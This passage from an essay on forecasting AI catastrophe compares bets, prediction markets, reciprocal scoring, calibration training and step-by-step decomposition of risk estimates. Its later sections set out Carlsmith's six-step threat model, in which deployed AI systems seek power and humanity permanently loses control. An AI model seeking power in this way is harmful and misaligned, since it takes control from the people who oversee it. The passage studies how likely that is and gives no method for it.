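A 0.4% sector on a wheel is too thin to see, so the interviewer would need something like a jar of 1,000 balls, four of them orange. Starting from very unlikely comparisons may also lead experts to give lower probabilities, as members of the public seem to have done when the XPT's organizers showed them a list that included death by lightning.

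### Paying the believer first

Another solution is to bet real money but pay the person who expects catastrophe up front, while they can still spend it. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan expected the world to survive, so he expected to be repaid.

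The bet is really a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. Doubling in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If r is the real interest rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed, and he cares only about the money, he should accept when

(1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³ ≤ 100

If r is zero, accepting makes sense only if he puts the risk at 50% or more. That threshold falls to 35% when r is 2%, and to about 6% when r is 5%. Someone who could borrow only at 6% should take the deal even if they think AI is perfectly safe. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing about p from the terms without a good estimate of r.

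Caplan's side of the bet is no easier to interpret, because Yudkowsky might die, go broke or refuse to pay. If Caplan thought the risk from AI was zero and could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, he would still break even on the bet with a 35% chance of not being paid his $200. The stakes are also so small that both men may have cared mainly about making a point in public.

An ordinary bank loan works in a similar way, since a borrower who expects extinction will never repay it if they are right. One reader addressed this in a comment on Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI with the wrong goals exists by the end of 2027. The reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, and argued that anyone who expects them should borrow from banks until further loans stop being worthwhile, then take the bet as well. The reader conceded that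 this fails for people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after AGI.

The bet is also awkward for people who think catastrophe is possible but unlikely. The money helps them only if they spend it before the catastrophe, but someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance they will have to repay it. If they keep the repayment in savings, they gain almost nothing from the bet even if the catastrophe happens.

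### Warning signs and markets

People can place ordinary bets on events that would come before a catastrophe and leave the economy working. For example, in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031, which is soon enough for most bettors to collect.

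It is hard to infer someone's belief about a catastrophe from a bet on the warning event. The same experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Even an honest 62% for the smaller event would leave most of the disagreement unresolved, because the disagreement is about how often a deadly accident would lead to something far worse. Superforecasters gave the warning event a higher probability than experts did, yet in the 2022 tournament they were much less worried about extinction. A bet on the accident would not have shown which group was more worried about extinction, and it might even have suggested that it was the superforecasters.

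A prediction market is a larger version of the same bet. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and its price should settle near the probability that they collectively give it. Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out on extinction, so its price should fall toward zero whatever traders believe. A contract that pays out if humanity survives can also be mispriced. If its price implied a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, a trader who was sure that the true risk was zero could pay 97 cents now and collect a dollar in 74 years. That is a return of about 0.04% a year, so few people would bother to correct the price.

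Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggested in 2023 that economists look at long-term interest rates instead of bets. People who expect to be either dead or very rich in 20 years have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates well before anything happened. Nobody needs to collect after a catastrophe for this to work. But rates also respond to government debt, inflation and ordinary growth, so the effect of a risk of a few percent would be hard to detect.

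### Paying people to predict one another

Intersubjective scoring rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Researchers can check these predictions within days, so the prize is worth the same to forecasters who expect a catastrophe by 2100 as to those who don't. But forecasters are then predicting each other's answers, not the catastrophe itself.

A game from 2004 shows the simplest form of rewarding agreement. Two strangers see the same picture, type a label for it and score if their labels match. Lehmann describes a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but doubts that the partner will. The player's best choice is to type "lynx". Rewarding agreement leads people to report what they think everyone knows and leave out what only they know.

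Reciprocal scoring tries to avoid the problem that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes it for catastrophe questions. The organizers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If Team A predicts 3% and Team B's median is 2%, Team A is off by one point and finds out the same week. Karger and his co-authors also recommend shadowing, in which forecasters answer the long-range question themselves and then predict the other team's answer.

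The scheme can encourage honest effort if forecasters believe that the other team is careful and honest and has seen much the same evidence. A forecaster's best guess at that team's median is then also their best guess at the answer, and nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from it. But nobody can gain that way if everyone writes 0% either, or if both teams secretly agree on a number. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

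Karger and other colleagues ran the main test in 2021, with encouraging results. They recruited 1,284 people online, gave them ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to a flat payment, a payment for accuracy or reciprocal scoring. The reciprocal group had to predict the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters and was significantly more accurate than the group on a flat payment. Lehmann objects that this test differs from the proposed method, in which two similar teams predict each other. Ordinary people who know they have to match superforecasters may simply try harder.

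Other evidence is mixed. In a 2025 study of unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues, scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In an Australian study of film revenues, people did much worse when researchers paid them for being close to the median guess than when researchers paid them for being close to the truth, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is still too thin to recommend any for practical use. Most are so complicated that respondents can't understand how they get paid.

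The XPT applied this idea to extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Readers could take this as a reason to trust the lower numbers, since people who understand their opponents may have better judgment in general. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that scores for predicting other forecasters and for predicting events are highly correlated, at least over short periods.

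The finding could also have arisen without any difference in judgment, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median forecast in a tournament is 1%, and everyone predicts a median halfway between their own belief and the true median. A participant who believes 0.1% predicts 0.55% and misses by less than half a point. A participant who believes 20% predicts 10.5% and misses by 9.5 points. The less worried participant is more accurate because most of the group is not very worried. Among the AI safety leaders whose median was 25%, the same two people would predict about 12.6% and 22.5%, and the more worried one would be much more accurate, even though the risk from AI is the same in both cases.

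This fits Karger and colleagues' finding that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. That mistake might be a reason for them to ask why so many informed people disagree with them, but it does not show that their own forecasts were too high. The superforecasters, who gave the lower numbers, were no more accurate than the experts on the first questions to resolve.

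If forecasters are paid only for predicting the other team's forecast, one who believes 10% and knows that the other team believes 1% has every incentive to write 1%. This would erase minority opinions, including correct ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock seem aware of the danger. They call scores based on these predictions a silver standard and would trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict events that researchers can check.

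### What the 23% in LEAP meant

LEAP uses a different version, in which a later panel judges the outcome. One of its first questions described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

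In November 2025 the institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected within days on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard first pointed out that the announcement had left out the words "best matching", and one of the report's authors agreed to restore them. A few days later Bouchard raised a deeper problem. The respondents had forecast a share of votes, which is different from a probability, just as expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

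The author defended the presentation on the grounds that the Forecasting Research Institute was using what the author called intersubjective resolution, in which a crowd's judgment stands in for the truth. This let the institute reward accurate answers to a question with no objective test. By early December, after a blogger called titotal had raised the same objection, the institute had changed its text. Its *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

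A short calculation shows how much the correction matters. Let r be an expert's probability that progress really is rapid, s the share of panelists who would then vote "rapid", and f the share who would vote "rapid" even if it were not. The expert should expect a share of

r × s + (1 − r) × f

Let r be the expert's probability that the outcome happens. The share of panelists the expert should expect to vote that it happened equals r if every panelist votes correctly, and otherwise only by coincidence. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal considers an expert who gives the outcome a 23% chance and expects 90% of panelists to vote for it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. This expert should expect a share of 36%, which is the best answer under squared error, the rule LEAP uses. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because the expert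 thinks that share is by far the most likely.

Solving the same formula for an expert's own probability of rapid progress shows that the published 23% could reflect different beliefs. An expert with titotal's view of the panel who expects 23% of panelists to vote "rapid" must think rapid progress only 4% likely. An expert who gives the same survey answer but expects 60% of panelists to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 5% if it is not, must think it 33% likely.

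The panel is unlikely to vote unanimously in 2030, because informed people disagree widely about even the slow scenario, which describes the least progress. The report's author said that some people thought it had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard put its chance of coming true by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

Many respondents may not have answered the question as written. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute's own report confused a vote share with a probability, so some panelists probably did too, though how many can't be determined from the results.

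The institute later asked economists directly for probabilities in a separate study with very similar scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists their figure for the slow one as 39%. Both figures imply slower progress than LEAP's, which were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. LEAP had found no systematic difference between economists and its other experts, so the different question may explain part of the gap, though the two groups also answered at different times.

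Ezra Karger defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes with the example of Bob, a stubborn man who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is of little use, but he may still predict his colleagues' votes well, and researchers can reward him for doing so. titotal replied that one number cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% might think the panel is equally likely to vote unanimously either way, or might think the panelists vote at random.

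titotal's solution is to ask for each expert's own probability first and then add questions that researchers can score. One of these asks what share of the panel would agree if the expert turned out to be right. The institute's spring 2026 question about AGI is already clearer than the scenario question. Whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists is a yes-or-no matter, so the answer is a probability, although it still includes the chance that the panel gets it wrong.

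A panel voting in 2030 can at least draw on five years of real progress. No panel will meet after an extinction, so a survey can only score experts' extinction forecasts against what other people believe today. It should publish each expert's own probability alongside that score, without combining the two.

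## Does calibration training work, and does it carry over to questions about AI?

An equivalent bet can only draw out a probability that an expert already has in mind. Calibration training aims to change how people arrive at such numbers, by showing them how often they are right. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who learns that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and who can then say 65% whenever they feel that way.

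### What happens in a session

Douglas Hubbard's company sells a three-to-four-hour online calibration course. Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested it on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts and described its contents in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The course opens with ten true-or-false statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", and ten questions about quantities, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. For each statement, trainees choose true or false and say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For each quantity, they give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer.

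Later tests have 20 questions of each kind. If a trainee's confidence on the statements averages 85%, she should get about 17 right, so if she gets 13, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. About 18 of her 20 ranges should contain the truth. The course classes trainees as not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores on the statements differ by more than two, and as probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their ranges contain the truth. These standards are lenient. Someone who always says 85% and is right only 75% of the time would still pass on the statements about six times in ten. Trainees therefore need many questions, and the course has 200 across six tests.

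After each test, trainees see the correct answers and their scores. Between tests they learn the equivalent bet and the premortem, in which they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why. They also learn to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it, because people who start with a narrow range rarely widen it enough.

### One round of feedback does most of the work

When Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the field in 1976, they found little research on whether training could correct poor calibration. Two of them then ran the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After each session, an experimenter showed them their scores and a graph of their calibration, and discussed the results with them for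 five to ten minutes.

Participants improved considerably after the first round of feedback, but the other ten sessions added little. A second experiment with three sessions gave the same pattern. About a third of the participants needed no training on some of the tasks, because they already used probabilities well.

People who improve that fast have probably learned something simple, such as to say "100%" less often. If so, survey organizers could train respondents in an afternoon. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Under 30 minutes of the more challenging version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. They compared matched groups, which is weaker evidence than a randomized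 comparison.

A simple lesson from calibration training may not apply to every task, though. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, and they could not explain why.

### Learning the subject and learning how much you know

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) tested whether calibration and knowledge of a subject improve together. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history, and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two named periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. After 100 slides, they randomly divided the students into three groups. One group saw graphs of their own calibration and got a few minutes of individual advice. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognize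 each period. The third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

Half of the slides were hard, and these are the results for them, before and after:

| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% | 0.287 → 0.233 |
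| Neither | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but left the students no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture made them better at telling the periods apart but did not reduce overconfidence, and on the easy slides it increased overconfidence from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the students had just learned a list of clear rules and so expected to classify nearly everything correctly. They compare this with a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, in which psychologists read more and more about a patient and grew much more confident in their judgments but hardly more accurate.

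Feedback had a limited benefit, as measured by Brier scores. A student who answered 50% for every slide would have scored 0.25. All three groups began with worse scores than that on the hard slides, because the Brier score heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Feedback brought students close to 0.25, mainly by discouraging answers of 0% and 100%, and most of their answers then fell between 30% and 70%. Only the students who had learned some art history ended up scoring better than 0.25.

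AI researchers are in much the same position as the students who heard the lecture. They learn a great deal about AI but rarely find out how well their probabilities match what happens. On this evidence, we might expect their knowledge to help them tell likely developments from unlikely ones, but we might also expect them to be overconfident.

### People who get feedback at work

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every forecast. A modern forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. Experienced bridge players are also well calibrated, and they learn whether they made their contract as soon as the hand is over. Kelly and Mandel add racetrack bettors, and point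 out that all three groups get prompt feedback.

Prompt feedback may not be the whole explanation. Weather forecasters predict the same few kinds of event over and over, and people who are bad at judging odds probably give up betting on horses. But the contrast with medicine and clinical psychology is suggestive. Stone and Opel observe that students in these fields learn the signs of each illness but get little help turning that knowledge into probabilities, and that doctors and psychologists often do badly on calibration tests.

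AI researchers get quick feedback on their experiments, but few write down beforehand how likely an experiment is to work. They get no feedback on questions about catastrophe.

### Training in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are a closer match to AI questions than general-knowledge quizzes, because nobody knows the answers when people respond. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Philip Tetlock, took part in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Developing expert political judgment*, a paper by some of the project's researchers, criticizes earlier training studies for relying on poorly motivated students and on one-off tasks, which could not show whether the gains lasted.

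In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and to take an hour of online training or none. Trainees learned to ask how often similar events had happened in the past, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they fit. They also learned to avoid overconfidence and excessive caution, and took a quiz that showed how closely their confidence matched their accuracy.

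In the results, confidence means the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely:

| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the effect lasted all year. The drop among people in teams was about as large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all forecasters, Moore and colleagues put the remaining overconfidence at 3% in their summary, although the averages they report, 65.4% confidence and 63.3% correct, differ by 2.1 points. Either figure is small compared with the 9 points typical of laboratory studies.

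The gain came mostly from lower confidence. Training reduced average confidence by about 1.5 points and raised the share of correct forecasts by less than one point. Extreme answers remained a problem, since forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts and 16% of those were wrong.

Studies disagree on whether training improves accuracy. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that it had improved forecasters' performance in the tournament's first two years. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues reanalyzed the tournament's data in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) and found no reliable gain. They compared 214 trained and 199 untrained newcomers from the second to fourth years, and had a language model rate their written explanations for dozens of patterns of reasoning. Trained forecasters scored higher on five patterns, including the use of statistics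 and of facts, but their accuracy differed from the untrained group's by only 0.01 standard deviations. In the second year, trained newcomers were more accurate by 0.34 standard deviations, but that could be due to chance, and the differences in the next two years were small.

This does not contradict the drop in overconfidence, because Moore and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy, while Karvetski and colleagues ranked forecasters by their Brier scores relative to other people's on the same questions. Small changes in overconfidence hardly affect a Brier score. If a forecaster working alone were overconfident by the same amount at every level of confidence, cutting the gap from 4.3 points to 2.0 would improve the score by only about 0.0014, compared with an average score of 0.14 in the last week before a question closed. Knowing more about the question, or updating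 a forecast when the news changes, would improve the score far more.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement about accuracy. With about 200 people in each group, the reanalysis has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2 standard deviations, so a small benefit from training is still possible. The reanalysis also left out the tournament's first year, which Mellers and colleagues had included.

The tournament results suggest that a short course helps people explain their forecasts better and slightly reduces their overconfidence. The results are much weaker evidence that it makes people better at telling which events will happen.

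### Better judgment or just less confidence?

Kelly and Mandel tested the intelligence analysts on city populations before and after Hubbard's course. The analysts were badly overconfident when they gave ranges. Their 90% ranges contained the truth only 56% of the time, averaged over the two tests, though they did much better after the course than before. They were already underconfident about true-or-false statements before the course, and the course made this worse. Their underconfidence averaged 12 points over the two tests. Analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other, even though both were about the populations of large cities.

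The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a similar test twice. But it isn't obvious that practice alone would make people more underconfident, whereas the course could. Its examples are mostly about overconfidence, and in the premortem people list only reasons why an answer might be wrong. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made the analysts less confident and did little to improve their ability to tell when confidence was justified. The art students showed a milder version of this. On the easy slides, they went from 4 points of overconfidence before feedback to 2 points of underconfidence after it.

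The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern raise a more basic objection. They argue that people trade accuracy for informativeness when they guess, so a narrow range may be a sensible choice. Suppose someone asks an AI expert when, in the next 100 years, machines will be able to do a surgeon's job. She could give a 60-year range that she is 90% sure of, or a 20-year range that she is 60% sure of. One simple way to value an answer is to multiply the chance that it is right by the number of years it rules out. The wide range then scores 36 and the narrow one 48. Most people would also find the narrow answer more useful in conversation. If people make this trade when researchers ask for a 90% range, training would teach them to answer the question as the researchers mean it, but would not teach them anything new about the subject.

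The objection is probably right about part of the effect. Feedback did not help the art students tell periods apart, and the analysts were no more accurate on true-or-false statements after the course. But the objection does not explain everything. In Heath and Tversky's experiment with 80% ranges, most people bet on their own range rather than on the matching lottery, even though those ranges were too narrow. People who knew they had sacrificed accuracy should have taken the lottery, unless they enjoyed betting on their own answers.

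Survey readers will take a 90% range literally, so it matters little whether experts give narrow ranges by mistake or out of conversational habit. A survey could get some of the benefit of training without doing any, for example by asking for each end of the range separately. Training also makes answers less useful if people learn to give very wide ranges. An expert who gives 2028 to 2300 for the arrival of AGI may be well calibrated, but that range is too wide to plan around.

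### Would it help with AI?

Calibration training seems most likely to help with AI timelines. Experts' ranges for hard quantities are usually too narrow, and the analysts' ranges improved a lot in a few hours of training. The practice questions should also ask for ranges, since the analysts' progress on ranges was unrelated to their progress on true-or-false statements. Nobody knows yet how much of the improvement would carry over from trivia such as Shakespeare's birth year to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

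Probabilities of extinction are a harder case because standard courses offer almost no practice with small probabilities. The tournament's organizers chose questions about events they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. On true-or-false statements, trainees never give a confidence below 50%, and they learn to avoid extreme answers, which would push a low estimate of extinction up. Suppose the person who learned to say 65% instead of 80% shrank all their log odds by the same proportion, a common correction for overconfidence. The same correction would raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.38% to about 8%, and the AI experts' from 3% to about 17%. Practice on true-or-false statements doesn't justify a change that large.

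Trainers could write questions about rare events instead, such as whether a particular country will have a major earthquake next month. Of 200 events that someone rates at 3%, about six should happen. If the true rate were 0.4%, probably one or none would, so a single session could expose the error. This might help people like the members of the public whose estimates fell sharply when the answer format changed. They would at least learn what 3% and 0.4% mean in practice, though they would still have to decide which of the two fits extinction.

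Tournament forecasters also saw their scores throughout the year, and Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that this helped keep them well calibrated. AI experts who forecast events in 2100 will get no such feedback. That matters less if they take the training just before the survey, as the analysts did before their second test.

Without feedback on outcomes, even the goal of calibration becomes doubtful. Two years after the training experiments, Lichtenstein and Joseph Kadane suggested in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They argue that someone who regards a set of events as interchangeable and gets no feedback on them should expect to be well calibrated only if they also think the events are independent. AI milestones are not independent. Suppose an expert gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance of happening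 by 2030, because they think there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough that would deliver all ten and that otherwise none will happen. The forecasts are reasonable, but the hit rate will be either 0% or 100%. A trainer who corrected the expert based on that record would make the forecasts worse.

Experts also have positions to defend. Moore and colleagues cite Tetlock's study of political experts, who were overconfident by more than 20 points on long-term questions in their own field but by only about 3 points on short-term questions outside it. Experts in AI surveys answer long-term questions about their own field. The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were well-informed amateurs with little to gain from bold claims, while many AI researchers have a public view on extinction, a job at an AI company or both. A researcher can accept that she was too sure about Mars and Venus without changing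 her mind about AI.

None of these training experiments used AI experts, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a panel of AI experts before asking them about catastrophe or timelines. The intelligence analysts are the closest comparison, because they also make uncertain judgments for a living and rarely learn how accurate they were. A good test on AI experts would train a random half of the panel and ask both easy and hard questions, to show whether training improved their judgment or only made them less confident.

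## Does breaking the risk into steps improve the estimate?

Calibration training tries to improve the person who answers the question, whereas decomposition changes the question itself. For AI risk, analysts have mostly used a chain, in which the catastrophe happens only if every step does. With three steps,

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula holds for any event that requires all three steps, but the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. To estimate the probability of B given A, the expert has to imagine a world in which A has happened, work out what else would probably be true there, and judge how likely B is in that world.

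### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of steps to AI catastrophe comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that are better than the best humans at powerful skills such as hacking or military strategy, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. Each probability is for the step happening by 2070, assuming that the steps above it have happened. The last two columns show the result of moving every step's probability by ten percentage points, with each capped at 100%.

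| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
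| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Carlsmith gives his reasons for each number. He leaves a 20% chance that the incentives to build planning systems won't be strong, because collections of narrow tools might do the work people expect those systems to do. He gives only 40% to the loss of power because a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of losing control of the world. He would also add a percentage point or two to the total for catastrophes that skip a step, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident.

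Few people could explain why a step deserves 65% rather than 75%, yet a ten-point difference at every step in the chain can raise the total risk from 5% to 13%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the steps gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He did not publish new numbers for the steps, but adding a little over seven points to each would have produced that increase.

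### How errors add up

In the table, every step shifts in the same direction. If an expert's errors are independent, some steps will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. Suppose each of Carlsmith's numbers is typically off by ten percentage points in a random direction. That is a relative error of 15% on a 65% step and 25% on a 40% step. Independent relative errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 45% here. The true product would then usually lie between about 3% and 7%.

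By the same reasoning, a chain of six independent judgments should beat a direct guess that is typically wrong by a factor of three if each judgment is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 1.6. If all six errors lean the same way, each judgment has to be within a factor of 1.2. Errors about AI risk seem likely to lean the same way, since the people in the 2022 XPT who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for nuclear war.

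Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analyzed random error mathematically in 1988 for another kind of split, in which an expert judges how likely an event is under each of several background conditions and how likely each condition is, then takes the weighted average. Whether this beats a direct judgment depends on how reliable the smaller judgments are. Suppose an expert gives an AI treaty a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with a treaty and 40% without one. The total is 25%. If all three numbers have independent errors of about ten points, the total has an error of about eight, slightly better than a direct guess that would be off by ten. Averaging reduces independent errors like these, but not a pessimism that affects every answer.

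### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky advises against multiplying the probabilities of stages at all. His example, from early 2016, was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

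Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and blames three mistakes:

- People judge the later steps as if they knew nothing about the earlier ones. Even those who try to take the earlier steps as given find it hard to change their minds as much as they would if they saw the steps happen.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding steps can drive the product as low as anyone likes.

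The first mistake can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the dangerous one, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and in the safe one each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should give each step, considered alone, a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six happen is about 27%, nearly all of it from the dangerous world. The correct probabilities to multiply, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened, are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%. They rise because each step that happens is evidence that the world is the dangerous one.

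Silver's forecast is weaker evidence than it seems, because Trump's nomination alone can't show that the 2% was wrong. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Silver's low starting number may have been reasonable. It says the error was giving Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, assuming he had already won the first four.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman replied that his probabilities had all been conditional on the earlier steps, and that nobody had offered him another plausible route. He agreed that conditioning is hard. His main evidence for using chains of steps was that businesses use them to predict what share of website visitors will become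 customers, and do much better than with a single guess. He gave no figures, and a business can measure how many visitors get through each stage, which nobody can do for the stages of an AI catastrophe.

Nate Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, observing that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will hover around 50% on each step. Multiplying the steps then gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this was a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking in six steps.

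Soares then tested himself. His probabilities for three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% risk. He predicted that using six steps would lower his estimate, and it fell eight points to 69%.

He also used the same method to get a low chance of survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, so the answer depends heavily on which outcome the analyst breaks into steps. Carlsmith made the good point in reply that survival doesn't strictly need all three, because a mediocre research culture might still solve an easy problem. He thinks some events do require many things to go a certain way, and gives the example of someone being struck by lightning while a shark eats them, shortly after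 winning the lottery. An analyst has to ask of each step whether the outcome could happen without it. Carlsmith's chain does better on that test than the survival chain, because it is hard to see how AI could take power without anyone building a powerful AI.

### When the steps and the total disagree

A person can answer both ways, which at least shows how large the gap is. The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's six premises to superforecasters and asked them for the overall probability too. Their median answers in May 2023, after they had discussed the questions as a group, were:

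| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their estimates for the individual steps. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted a gap in this direction, but the data don't show which estimate is better.

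The steps did show where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed, which the totals alone would have hidden. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, whose product was 42% for them and 21% for him. Their lower total came entirely from the last three, whose product was 0.5% for them and 25% for him. They thought dangerous AI was likely but that people would nearly always stop it in time. The two sides can therefore argue specifically about whether people would stop it, and evidence on that may arrive long before 2070. The last step is also partly a question about values, because it depends on how bad a future under AI control would be, and forecasting skill doesn't help answer that.

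### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

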